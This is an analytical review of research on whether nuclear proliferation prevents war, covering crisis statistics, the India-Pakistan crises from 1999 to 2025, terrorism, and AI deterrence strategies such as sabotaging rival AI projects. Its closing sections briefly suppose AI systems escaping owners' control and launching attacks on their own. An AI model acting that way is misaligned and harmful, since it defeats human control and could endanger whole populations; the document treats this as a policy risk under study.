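Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, compared how violent crises became once they had begun, using the International Crisis Behavior project's list of more than 400 crises since 1918. Crises involving nuclear-armed states were more likely to end without violence, and the more such states were involved, the less likely war was. The result held after they allowed for the participants' non-nuclear strength. Of all the studies, this one comes closest to testing whether more nuclear states are better. But a crisis with several nuclear-armed participants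 is not necessarily between nuclear-armed enemies, since some may be allies. Asal and Beardsley also warned that their findings do not suggest that adding nuclear-armed states to a crisis can prevent war.

A lower chance of war in each crisis would not help much if nuclear weapons also caused more crises. Ten crises with a 20 per cent chance of war each would produce two wars on average, while 25 crises with a 10 per cent chance each would produce two and a half. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all the crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the weapons had little effect on the number of crises. They also found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence, but that states with a nuclear weapons programme had more crises.

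Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, asked whether a state's experience with nuclear weapons matters. He found that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with force or threats, and that their opponents were more likely to respond the same way to challenges from them. Over time, both effects reversed. The early years fit Kahl's warning about reckless newcomers, while the later ones fit Waltz's belief that states learn to live with nuclear weapons. But most of the experience in the data belongs to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. It is hard to separate the effect of experience from whatever else those five have in common, and North Korea may not follow the same path.

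### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree largely because nuclear-armed states have hardly ever fought each other on a large scale. The only conflict between two of them that regularly appears on lists of wars is the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil, in Kashmir. Results can therefore depend on how a researcher classifies that conflict.

*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) counts 1,115 pair-years between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons, and about 565,000 in which at least one did not. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 wars broke out in the larger group.

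| How Kargil is classified | Yearly rate of war, both armed | Yearly rate of war, all other pairs | Apparent effect of the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 0 | 0.018% | Prevents war completely |
| A war | 0.090% | 0.018% | Makes war five times as likely |

One entry in the data thus determines whether nuclear weapons appear to prevent war entirely or to cause it. Estimates in the millions usually come from data in which one group had no wars. Such data cannot set an upper limit on the true ratio, so the reported number mostly reflects the method of calculation.

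The same scarcity affects research on how nuclear crises end. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins re-examined a well-known finding that the state with more warheads tends to win. When Higgins calculated the uncertainty correctly, that advantage was no longer statistically significant. The results tentatively favoured an arsenal that can survive an attack, as Waltz would have expected, but Higgins warned that such crises are too rare to support firm conclusions.

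Both rows of the table also rest on a poor comparison, because most of the 565,000 pair-years belong to states that would never fight anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith ask whether a theory of nuclear rivalry should make a prediction about Botswana and Costa Rica. Nuclear-armed pairs also differ greatly. Of the 44 in their data, 25 had no conflict. India and Pakistan contributed under 2 per cent of the nuclear pair-years but about a quarter of the conflict on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale. An average across all 44 pairs is therefore a poor guide to either India and Pakistan or Britain and France.

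Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since states with dangerous enemies are the most likely to want the bomb. Suppose that bitter rivals fight once in 20 years and ordinary pairs of states once in 1,000. If only the bitter rivals get the bomb, and it halves their risk of war, they will still fight 25 times as often as ordinary pairs. Someone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the bomb makes war more likely.

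Comparing the same state before and after it gets the bomb can mislead in the opposite direction. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) covers the years from 1945 to 2001. According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, it found that the closer a state gets to a bomb, the greater its risk of attack, especially over territory. That risk drops dramatically once the state has the weapons, though not below the risk for states that never sought them. Getting the bomb therefore looks very protective if we compare the years after it with the years just before, when the programme itself was attracting attacks.

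Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to get around this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a state builds the bomb but has no other influence on whether it fights. Any link between that factor and war should then come from the bomb itself. They concluded that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. Researchers who reran the analysis in 2020 got the same figure for diplomatic status but did not check the result on conflict.

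The technique requires a factor that affects a country's wars only through its nuclear plans, and such a factor is hard to think of. Industrial strength, for example, makes it easier to build both nuclear weapons and tanks. Kroenig and Trager (2015) looked for a suitable factor for their study of nuclear-armed states, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, but could not find one.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a war. The usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths, and Kargil is close to it. Steve Miller, in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, explains that the Correlates of War data treat Kargil as part of a dispute that began in 1993. It qualifies as a war only because years of small clashes bring the total to around 1,000, and as few as 352 people may have died in 1999. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in *India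 – Pakistan*, puts the deaths at over 1,000. A researcher who records only the year a dispute starts could date the war to 1993, before either country had declared itself nuclear-armed.

Even a perfect count of battle deaths between two states would miss the wars they fight through others. In the 1980s the United States armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet army, but no American units took part. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies got mixed results because they left out these conflicts. When they included them, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If nuclear weapons push wars into other countries, the peace between their owners is real, but other people suffer for it, and Waltz's definition of peace leaves out that harm.

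### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear-armed rivals might avoid large wars but fight more small ones, a pattern political scientists call the stability–instability paradox. If each has a second-strike capability, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, and both know it. A government may then feel free to seize a border district or back a rebellion, because its enemy would be foolish to respond with nuclear weapons.

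The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart described the idea in 1956, and the American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it in 1965. It worried Western planners, who feared that a secure Soviet arsenal would tempt Moscow to invade western Europe. Some wanted to preserve a real risk that a conventional war there would turn nuclear, for instance by relying more on short-range nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager note that these strategists avoided the word "destabilize" and instead spoke of "coupling" conventional and nuclear war.

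Suppose a government would gain 2 from seizing a district and lose 500 in a nuclear war. If the seizure carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the expected loss is 5, which exceeds the gain, so the government does not attempt it. If better-protected arsenals reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the seizure becomes worthwhile. In this example, making the arsenals safer raises the total risk of nuclear war, because the government would not otherwise have attempted the seizure.

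Kroenig and Trager made a similar argument with a formal model. If state A can destroy all of B's nuclear weapons by striking first, each state has a reason to fire first in a war. Both can see that a conventional war would probably turn nuclear at once, so neither starts one. If both arsenals can survive an attack, the states no longer have this reason to fire first, and a conventional war becomes a realistic choice.

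In 2015, the American political scientist Robert Powell described another way small wars can arise between nuclear-armed rivals. In his model, using more force improves a state's chances on the battlefield but also makes nuclear war more likely. A strong country may therefore hold back its full strength against a weaker nuclear-armed one. If the weaker country cares more about the dispute, this restraint gives it a chance to challenge the stronger one.

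Suppose the weaker country values the disputed territory at 10 and its losses from fighting at 2. If the stronger country would respond with full force, the weaker one might have a 10 per cent chance of winning, and an attack would be worth 1 − 2 = −1. If fear of escalation limits the response, the weaker country's chance might rise to 40 per cent, and the attack would be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Even after subtracting 1 for the risk of nuclear war, the attack would still be worth 1. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur has argued that Pakistan reasoned in much this way about India.

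In Snyder's account, states start small wars because they feel safe from escalation, while in Powell's, a weak state starts them because its stronger enemy does not feel safe. Policies that make arsenals more secure should therefore encourage small wars if Snyder is right, but may discourage them if Powell is right.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, doubted that the paradox would have much effect, because an attacker could never be sure of keeping a small war under control. Schram makes the related point that the threat of unintended escalation keeps nuclear-armed states from fighting large conventional wars. These arguments pose a problem for both sides of the main debate. Waltz thought that states could control their weapons reliably, but if everyone believed that, they would have less reason to fear a small war. Sagan wants to eliminate accidents, but the possibility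 of accidents may be part of what discourages fighting.

Kroenig and Trager tested the paradox on 624 pair-years from 1950 to 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver the weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarized dispute in 10 per cent of years, compared with 4 per cent for the others. After they allowed for distance, trade, military strength and other differences, the estimated yearly chance of a dispute was 0.5 per cent for stable pairs and 0.05 per cent for the others. The direction of the result was the same when they left out the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

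The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The margin of error for the less stable pairs reaches 0.4 per cent, nearly as high as the estimate for the stable ones. The disputes include threats and shows of force, so the result is better evidence that stable pairs quarrel more than that they fight more wars. The data end in 1992, so they cover very little of India and Pakistan's time as nuclear-armed rivals.

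Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much a pair of nuclear-armed states would have fought without nuclear weapons. They used a weighted average of other pairs whose conflicts had followed a similar pattern until both states in the original pair were armed. They treated any later difference in conflict between the original pair and this average as the effect of nuclear weapons.

| Pair | Both armed from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the artificial pair |
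|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same, near zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower, but with only four years of data |

Only India and Pakistan fit the general paradox. Powell's version does slightly better because it correctly predicts no increase in conflict between China and India. In Bailo and Goldsmith's judgment, the two countries cared too little about their border dispute by then to risk much over it. But Powell's version also predicts more conflict between North Korea and the United States, which the data do not show.

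These tests have weaknesses too. Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, make up 57 per cent of the artificial India–Pakistan pair, so the comparison was almost bound to look calm after 1990. The conflict scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same top score for fatalities. As a result, the five-year average is higher around 1999 than around the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed far more people.

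The North Korean test measures conflict only between North Korea and the United States. It therefore leaves out the 46 sailors who died in 2010 when a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*. Yet a state that felt protected by its bomb might well attack its main enemy's non-nuclear ally, so the test cannot rule out that the bomb emboldened North Korea. Bailo and Goldsmith rightly point out, though, that North Korea had killed Americans and South Koreans long before it had the bomb.

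### India and Pakistan, 1999–2025

Sagan and Waltz both treated India and Pakistan as an important test of their theories. The two countries fought over Kashmir in 1947–49 and 1965, and fought again in 1971, when East Pakistan broke away to become Bangladesh. Since their nuclear tests of May 1998 they have had five major crises.

| Crisis | What set it off | Force used | Deaths in the fighting | How it ended |
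|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 1999 | Pakistani troops seized heights near Kargil | Infantry, artillery and Indian air strikes | Estimates from 352 to over 1,000 | Pakistan withdrew |
| December 2001 – October 2002 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | A million troops faced each other, with shelling | No war, but hundreds of Indian soldiers died in mine blasts and accidents | Both armies stood down |
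| September 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Indian commandos raided across the Line of Control | Pakistan reported two; India claimed many more | Pakistan denied that the raid had happened |
| February 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama | Air strikes by both sides and an air battle | At least seven, in an Indian helicopter shot down by its own side | Pakistan returned a captured pilot |
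| May 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam | Missiles, drones, aircraft and artillery | About 50 in Pakistan and over 20 in India, by each government's early count | Ceasefire after four days |

The Line of Control is the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. In the winter before the Kargil fighting, Pakistani soldiers crossed it and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the season. Pakistan's government described the soldiers as local militants. India retook many of the posts with infantry and artillery. It also used its air force, but ordered the pilots not to cross the line. The fighting drove 70,000 people from their homes. In July the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. UCDP attributes the withdrawal to heavy losses and a lack of international support.

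Waltz took Kargil as confirmation of his view. He had claimed only that nuclear weapons would keep fighting over disputed land limited, not that they would protect the land. Neither India nor Pakistan attacked the other's heartland, and he thought calling the episode a war stretched the definition. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Limited War Under the Nuclear Shadow in South Asia* concluded instead that the fighting disproved the belief that nuclear-armed states do not go to war directly with each other.

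Sagan was more interested in how the fighting began. In his view, Pakistan's army planned a dangerous operation in secret, expected India to accept it, and thought too little about what would happen if India did not. Sharif later said that the generals had not told him the full plan. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, wrote that American officials believed during the crisis that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles. He also wrote that Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton raised this. Pervez Musharraf, then the army chief, insisted that he had briefed Sharif and denied that Pakistan had made any nuclear preparations.

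Sagan better explains why the Kargil fighting started, and Waltz why it stayed limited. We cannot be sure how much Sharif knew, because he had good reason to accuse Musharraf of acting alone, and Musharraf, who overthrew him that October, had good reason to deny it. But even if Sharif approved the whole plan, Pakistan's leaders badly misjudged how India would respond, only a year after the nuclear tests that should have made them more careful.

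The crisis of 2001–02 ended without a war, but the U.S. Institute of Peace describes an imminent danger of war by design, accident or inadvertence. In January 2002 India removed a senior general, reportedly because he had moved his tanks too close to the border. Sagan had this kind of risk in mind, though the general's removal also shows that civilian leaders could correct it. In May gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' wives and children, at an army camp in Kashmir, and India again came close to attacking. American diplomats persuaded Musharraf, by then president, to promise to stop militants from crossing the line, which gave India a reason to wait.

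India's army had taken about three weeks to get into position, long enough for Pakistan to prepare and for other governments to intervene. By 2004, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace, people in India were discussing reorganizing the armed forces to make limited war more feasible. India did not strike after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In the three later crises, however, it struck within 11, 12 and 15 days of the attacks that set them off, using small forces that did not need a general mobilization.

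Violence between India and Pakistan also rose and fell while both had nuclear weapons, so the changes must have had other causes, such as politics in both countries and the state of the insurgency in Kashmir. A ceasefire in November 2003 reduced fighting along the Line of Control for most of the next decade. UCDP counts eight consecutive years of active conflict from 2013 to 2020, meaning at least 25 battle deaths a year. The two countries agreed on another ceasefire in February 2021, and the conflict stayed below that threshold until 2025.

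The 2016 raid ended quickly because Pakistan said that nothing had happened except shelling, and so had no reason to retaliate. The 2019 crisis was harder to contain. Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, their first strike on Pakistan outside Kashmir since the 1971 war. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs on the Indian side of Kashmir and shot down an Indian fighter. During the air battle, an Indian missile crew mistook one of its own helicopters for an enemy aircraft and shot it down, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. If Pakistan had been blamed for those deaths, India would have had a stronger reason to attack again. Pakistan returned the captured pilot two days later, which allowed both governments to claim success.

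### Ganguly and Kapur on India's restraint

Sumit Ganguly and S. Paul Kapur, two specialists on South Asian security, disagree about what nuclear weapons did in these crises. Ganguly argues that the conflicts had political causes and that nuclear weapons kept them from growing into larger wars. Kapur argues that the weapons encouraged Pakistan to start the conflicts. In his view, a nuclear-armed Pakistan could challenge India over Kashmir without fearing a full-scale invasion, and could hope that the risk of nuclear war would bring in outside powers.

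Kapur and Ganguly also disagree about why India did not cross the Line of Control in 1999. Kapur quotes V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, who said political leaders wanted to win international support. Ganguly doubts this because the Indian public was angry, an election was approaching, and the government had few qualms about using force. He infers that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back, but acknowledges that no Indian leader has clearly said so.

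Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. They also criticise Kapur's use of a statement by Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister, who said her country saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to any future war. Kapur took this as a sign that the weapons emboldened Pakistan, but a leader can believe that a bomb prevents war without becoming more willing to start a fight. Bhutto was also out of office during the Kargil fighting.

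Ganguly and Kapur could both be partly right. Pakistan may have attacked because it expected its weapons to limit India's response, and India may have limited its response because of those weapons. In that case the bomb helped both cause and contain the fighting. It is hard to tell whether India and Pakistan would have fought more or less without it. We might compare the 1990s with the quieter years between the 1971 war and the late 1980s. But a large insurgency began in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1989, at about the time both countries became able to build a bomb, so here too either could explain the increase in fighting.

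### What the fighting of May 2025 changes

On 7 May 2025 India attacked nine sites that it said belonged to militant groups. Some were outside disputed Kashmir, in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that night, and over the next three days the two sides exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire. On 10 May India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. A ceasefire followed that afternoon. President Trump announced it and took credit, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

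The fighting makes Powell's argument less convincing as a description of India today. If fear of escalation made India hold back, it held back less each time. In 1999 its aircraft stayed on its own side of the line. In 2016 its soldiers crossed the line by a short distance, in 2019 its aircraft hit one site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 its missiles hit military bases across the country. Pakistan had more nuclear weapons in 2025 than in 1999, so its arsenal alone cannot explain India's earlier restraint. That slightly favours Kapur's account of Kargil, in which India held back mainly out of concern for foreign opinion. Ganguly could reply that India still sent no ground troops into Pakistan.

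Snyder's version fits Indian behaviour in 2025 better, because Indian leaders seemed confident that Pakistan would not answer limited strikes with nuclear weapons. Afterwards Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would not give in to nuclear blackmail. Waltz had long argued that such blackmail seldom works, but he expected this to discourage attacks rather than make a government more willing to launch them.

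Waltz could still argue that the limits held. The fighting lasted four days, killed far fewer people than the wars of 1965 and 1971, and stopped before either country's survival was in danger. But the limits were much looser than at Kargil. Each crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that they can go a little further next time, and neither knows which step would be too far. Horowitz found that nuclear-armed states behave more cautiously as they gain experience, but India and Pakistan attacked a wider range of targets in this conflict than at any other time in their 27 years of open nuclear rivalry.

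The fighting supports Sagan's warning about confusion more than his warning about disobedient officers. As far as we know, political leaders on both sides authorized the main attacks. On the last day, however, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. Indian officials could have read the announcement as a deliberate threat, a routine precaution or a mistake, and they had only hours to decide. Pakistani commanders had far less time to judge what an incoming missile was carrying. India's accidental launch had created the same problem in 2022.

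India and Pakistan both seem to have concluded that they need more conventional missiles. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for them, which would let it hit back at Indian bases without using nuclear weapons. This may make Pakistan less likely to use a nuclear weapon early in a war. It also means the next crisis could begin with larger missile attacks by both sides, and each country would have to judge very quickly whether any of the incoming missiles were nuclear.

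## Small groups and AI systems as the additional actors

Only governments have owned nuclear weapons so far. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010), Waltz wrote that having the weapons matters more than who has them, because even mean or unstable governments become careful once they own them. But governments share several features that other actors may lack. The table compares governments with these other actors on five conditions that Waltz's argument depends on.

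| What the argument needs | Nuclear-armed states | Small groups | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Nine, and Waltz imagined eighteen at most | Possibly thousands, if the weapon is easy to make | Few leading developers, but any number of copies |
| Slow entry | Two new ones in 45 years | None known to have had a nuclear weapon | Others catch up within months |
| Territory to lose | Yes | Usually not | Yes for states that build AI, no for the systems themselves |
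| A known sender | Usually, if the weapon is a missile | Often not | Often not |
| One authority over use | Usually | Within each group | Only while people keep control of the system |

AI matters here both as something governments build and as an actor in its own right. Much of the older reasoning about states may still apply to a government that builds a powerful AI system, because the government has cities an enemy can threaten, but it may not apply to an AI system that acts on its own and has no cities.

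### Terrorists and the bomb

Sagan and Waltz argued about terrorism in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest in 2010. Sagan warned that more nuclear-armed states would give terrorists more chances to steal or buy a bomb. He doubted that threats of retaliation would deter them, so he wanted to keep nuclear weapons and materials out of their reach. Several groups had already tried to acquire them. In 1977 the Red Army Faction, a West German left-wing group, attacked an American base hoping to steal nuclear weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought recruits in the Russian armed forces in the 1990s, and used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway after its nuclear efforts failed. Al-Qaeda recruited senior Pakistani nuclear scientists.

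Waltz did not discuss any of this in his opposing essay. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan pointed out that the word "terrorism" never appeared in it and said that Waltz had "no credible way to address it". The complaint is fair to the essay, but Waltz did address terrorism in the 2003 edition of their joint book. He argued that terrorists stay safe by keeping their groups small and secret, whereas getting and keeping a bomb would force them to take in suppliers, technicians and guards.

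In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz called terrorists "a big annoyance" and said they may occasionally do a fair amount of damage. He mentioned the roughly three thousand deaths of September 2001, but took comfort that terrorists cannot tear a society apart or occupy and govern territory. He thought people should be relieved that weak enemies had replaced strong ones.

Waltz's argument does not explain how anyone would deter a terrorist group that had a bomb. He was saying that the world could bear the damage, which follows from his narrow definition of peace. That will do little to reassure someone who wants to prevent any nuclear explosion in a city.

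The political scientist John Mueller offers a better defence, which is that terrorists will almost certainly never get a bomb. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2010) quotes his view that the likelihood "seems to be vanishingly small". He imagined a group having to clear about twenty hurdles, from finding the material to setting off the device. With an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

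That figure is very sensitive to the odds at each hurdle. With a 70 per cent chance at each, the group would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts. The hurdles are also not independent, because a guard who hands over a finished weapon removes most of them at once. That possibility is why the number of nuclear-armed states matters to Sagan's argument even if no government would knowingly arm terrorists. Deterrence can still work on a government that might arm them, if investigators could trace the bomb to it.

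### When the weapon is easy to make

In 1963 President Kennedy speculated that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970 and fifteen to twenty by 1975. Waltz thought the weapons spread more slowly than that because most countries feel secure enough without them. That may be true of governments, but it cannot explain why no small group has a bomb, since among billions of people some will always want one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make.

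The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expected people to destroy many cities, whether out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. He called those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". His hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments became far better at policing their people and cooperating with each other. He defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

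A weapon that is somewhat harder to make can be just as dangerous if it does more harm. Bostrom imagined a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a germ in a year that kills billions after a single release, he thought civilization would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom also described a danger that needs only two actors, which he called "safe first strike". If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, neither superpower could have counted on retaliating, and fear alone might have pushed two ordinary governments into war. This is the familiar problem of second-strike capability, which Waltz addresses by considering what sensible governments have reason to do. His argument applies much less to the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who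 would use a weapon whatever the consequences. If one actor in a million is like this, the danger is small when nine actors own weapons but serious when a million do.

### Sotos's model of survival

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2017) estimated how long a civilization lasts from the number of actors able to end it. Suppose *E* actors each have a yearly chance *P* of ending civilization. The chance that civilization survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which has the same form as the chance of avoiding nuclear accidents. When *P* is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

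For example, if 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of releasing a civilization-ending germ, *E* × *P* is 0.001, and the median survival time is about 700 years. The table gives the results for other numbers of actors. The last column gives the yearly chance per actor that would make the median 1,000 years.

| Actors able to end civilization | Median survival at a yearly chance of one in a million each | Yearly chance each that gives 1,000 years |
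|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 350,000 years | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1,000 | about 700 years | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years | 1 in 260 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 8 months | 1 in 1.4 billion |

Sotos put the number of actors for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The figure of 180,000 is roughly how many people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses it to calculate a median of 3.8 years. The figure of one million is closer to a forecast, since Sotos imagined hospitals around the world employing that many people to write custom viruses for cancer patients.

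The model assumes that the actors decide independently, that their number and each one's yearly chance of using the technique stay constant, and that the first use always ends civilization. It also leaves out near misses, which might frighten people into taking precautions. Sotos noted that differences between people make the outlook worse, since anyone who learns the technique in order to use it has a 100 per cent yearly chance of doing so.

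However, uncertainty about the average improves the outlook. If 10,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of destroying civilization, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If we think the chance is equally likely to be zero for all of them or two in a million for all of them, the figure rises to 57 per cent.

The figure of 180,000 is almost certainly too high for today. If that many people had been able to end civilization since the end of 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilization would have had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving to the end of 2026. Sotos accepted that far fewer people engineer organisms than write about genetics, and he counted only actors who can both make a weapon and deliver it. His model is therefore more useful for showing how the risk grows with the number of actors than for predicting when civilization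 will end. Under the model, no plausible improvement in people's behaviour could make up for a rise from two actors to a million.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. If every government expected this, they reasoned, none would try to race ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the stalemate between nuclear powers that both have a second-strike capability.

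The plan resembles Cold War deterrence less than its name suggests. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that it relies on a constant threat to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that their plan does not depend on retaliation and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

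*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why retaliation matters. Suppose an attacker loses *I* by launching a nuclear first strike, which has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above 122. If enough enemy weapons can survive to cut that chance to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100.

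In the paper's model of the AI race, the loser has no such means of retaliating. Holding back does not protect a state either, because everyone suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore restrains a racing state less than the fear of nuclear war does.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the winner of an AI race would dominate. A rival might stay close behind or steal the winning model, and its nuclear weapons might still survive an attack. They also list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails four of them. Nobody has agreed which step in AI development should provoke an attack, and secret projects may be hard to detect. A state may not know who attacked it, because an AI could imitate another country's methods. Governments also don't share an understanding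 of the rules. The other three conditions are uncertain, in their view: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the owner could keep control of its AI, which, unlike a nuclear warhead, might launch an attack by itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could tell who carried it out. They also propose that AI research running with no human involvement should trigger sabotage. But companies may hand over their research to AI gradually, and a rival would have to judge from outside when the handover was complete. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government could miss a real advance or mistake ordinary work for a dangerous one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, says the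 plan assumes that outsiders can see when a project reaches some level of progress and that stopping it there is enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. Mazarr and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation argued that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. If success is worth 100 and sabotage does 10 in damage beyond the loss of the project, the state should continue unless it thinks sabotage is more than 91 per cent likely to succeed. If the attack would lead to a nuclear war that did 9,900 in damage, a 1 per cent chance would be enough to deter the state. But the attacker would suffer in that war too, so its rival may not believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it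 down.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an uncontrolled race would also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that the risk of escalation rises either way, but adds that deterrence would work only if the main parties already believed in it, and probably only for a time, because hardware and algorithms would improve. The nuclear record gives another reason for caution. States were most exposed to attack while they were still building a bomb, and keeping AI projects open to sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja want, would prolong the equivalent period for AI. In Iran, which they use as an example, bombing delayed the nuclear program by only months and left inspectors knowing less about it.

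### Capabilities that spread in months

The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States did, and China did so after nineteen years. AI spreads much faster, partly because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still only months behind the best public models.

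Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that new owners would have time to adjust, and a lag of a few months gives them very little. Publication also makes a capability available everywhere on the same day, so states cannot adjust to new owners one at a time. Sotos's model shows how much the speed of spread could matter. A median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of dangerous actors grows by 1 per cent a year, and to less than nine if their number doubles every year. Such doubling could not continue for long, but by then there would already be about 400 times as many actors.

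Someone who asks an AI how to make a dangerous germ still needs a laboratory, materials and some skill, so the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows more slowly than the number with access to a good model. The lag between the best models and open models also helps defenders, who can use the best models first. If open models are six months behind, software companies that need four months to find and fix the flaws that the best models reveal will finish in time, but companies that need a year will be exposed for six months.

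Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to slow the spread by keeping advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and hostile states. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose this approach in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They doubt that governments could restrict access for long, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also fear that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could do widespread harm. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving the filters that catch fraudulent email instead of trying to stop AI from writing it.

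Several RAND researchers also favour resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to protect their own infrastructure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

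Resilience is the better policy when society can recover from an attack and learn from it, as it can from most fraud and most cyberattacks. It is less adequate against a germ that could kill billions after one release. Sotos pointed out that a defence against such a germ has to be widely available before the germ spreads, which for a new disease could mean producing billions of doses. There is a good case for restricting access to counter threats of this kind, but AI models may be the wrong thing to restrict. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. That would hinder attackers however widely AI had spread.

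### AI systems as actors

Sotos allowed that machines could count as actors in his model if they had the means to end civilization. Waltz's argument about deterrence may not apply to such machines, because it depends on rulers who fear the destruction of their country, and an AI system may not have that fear.

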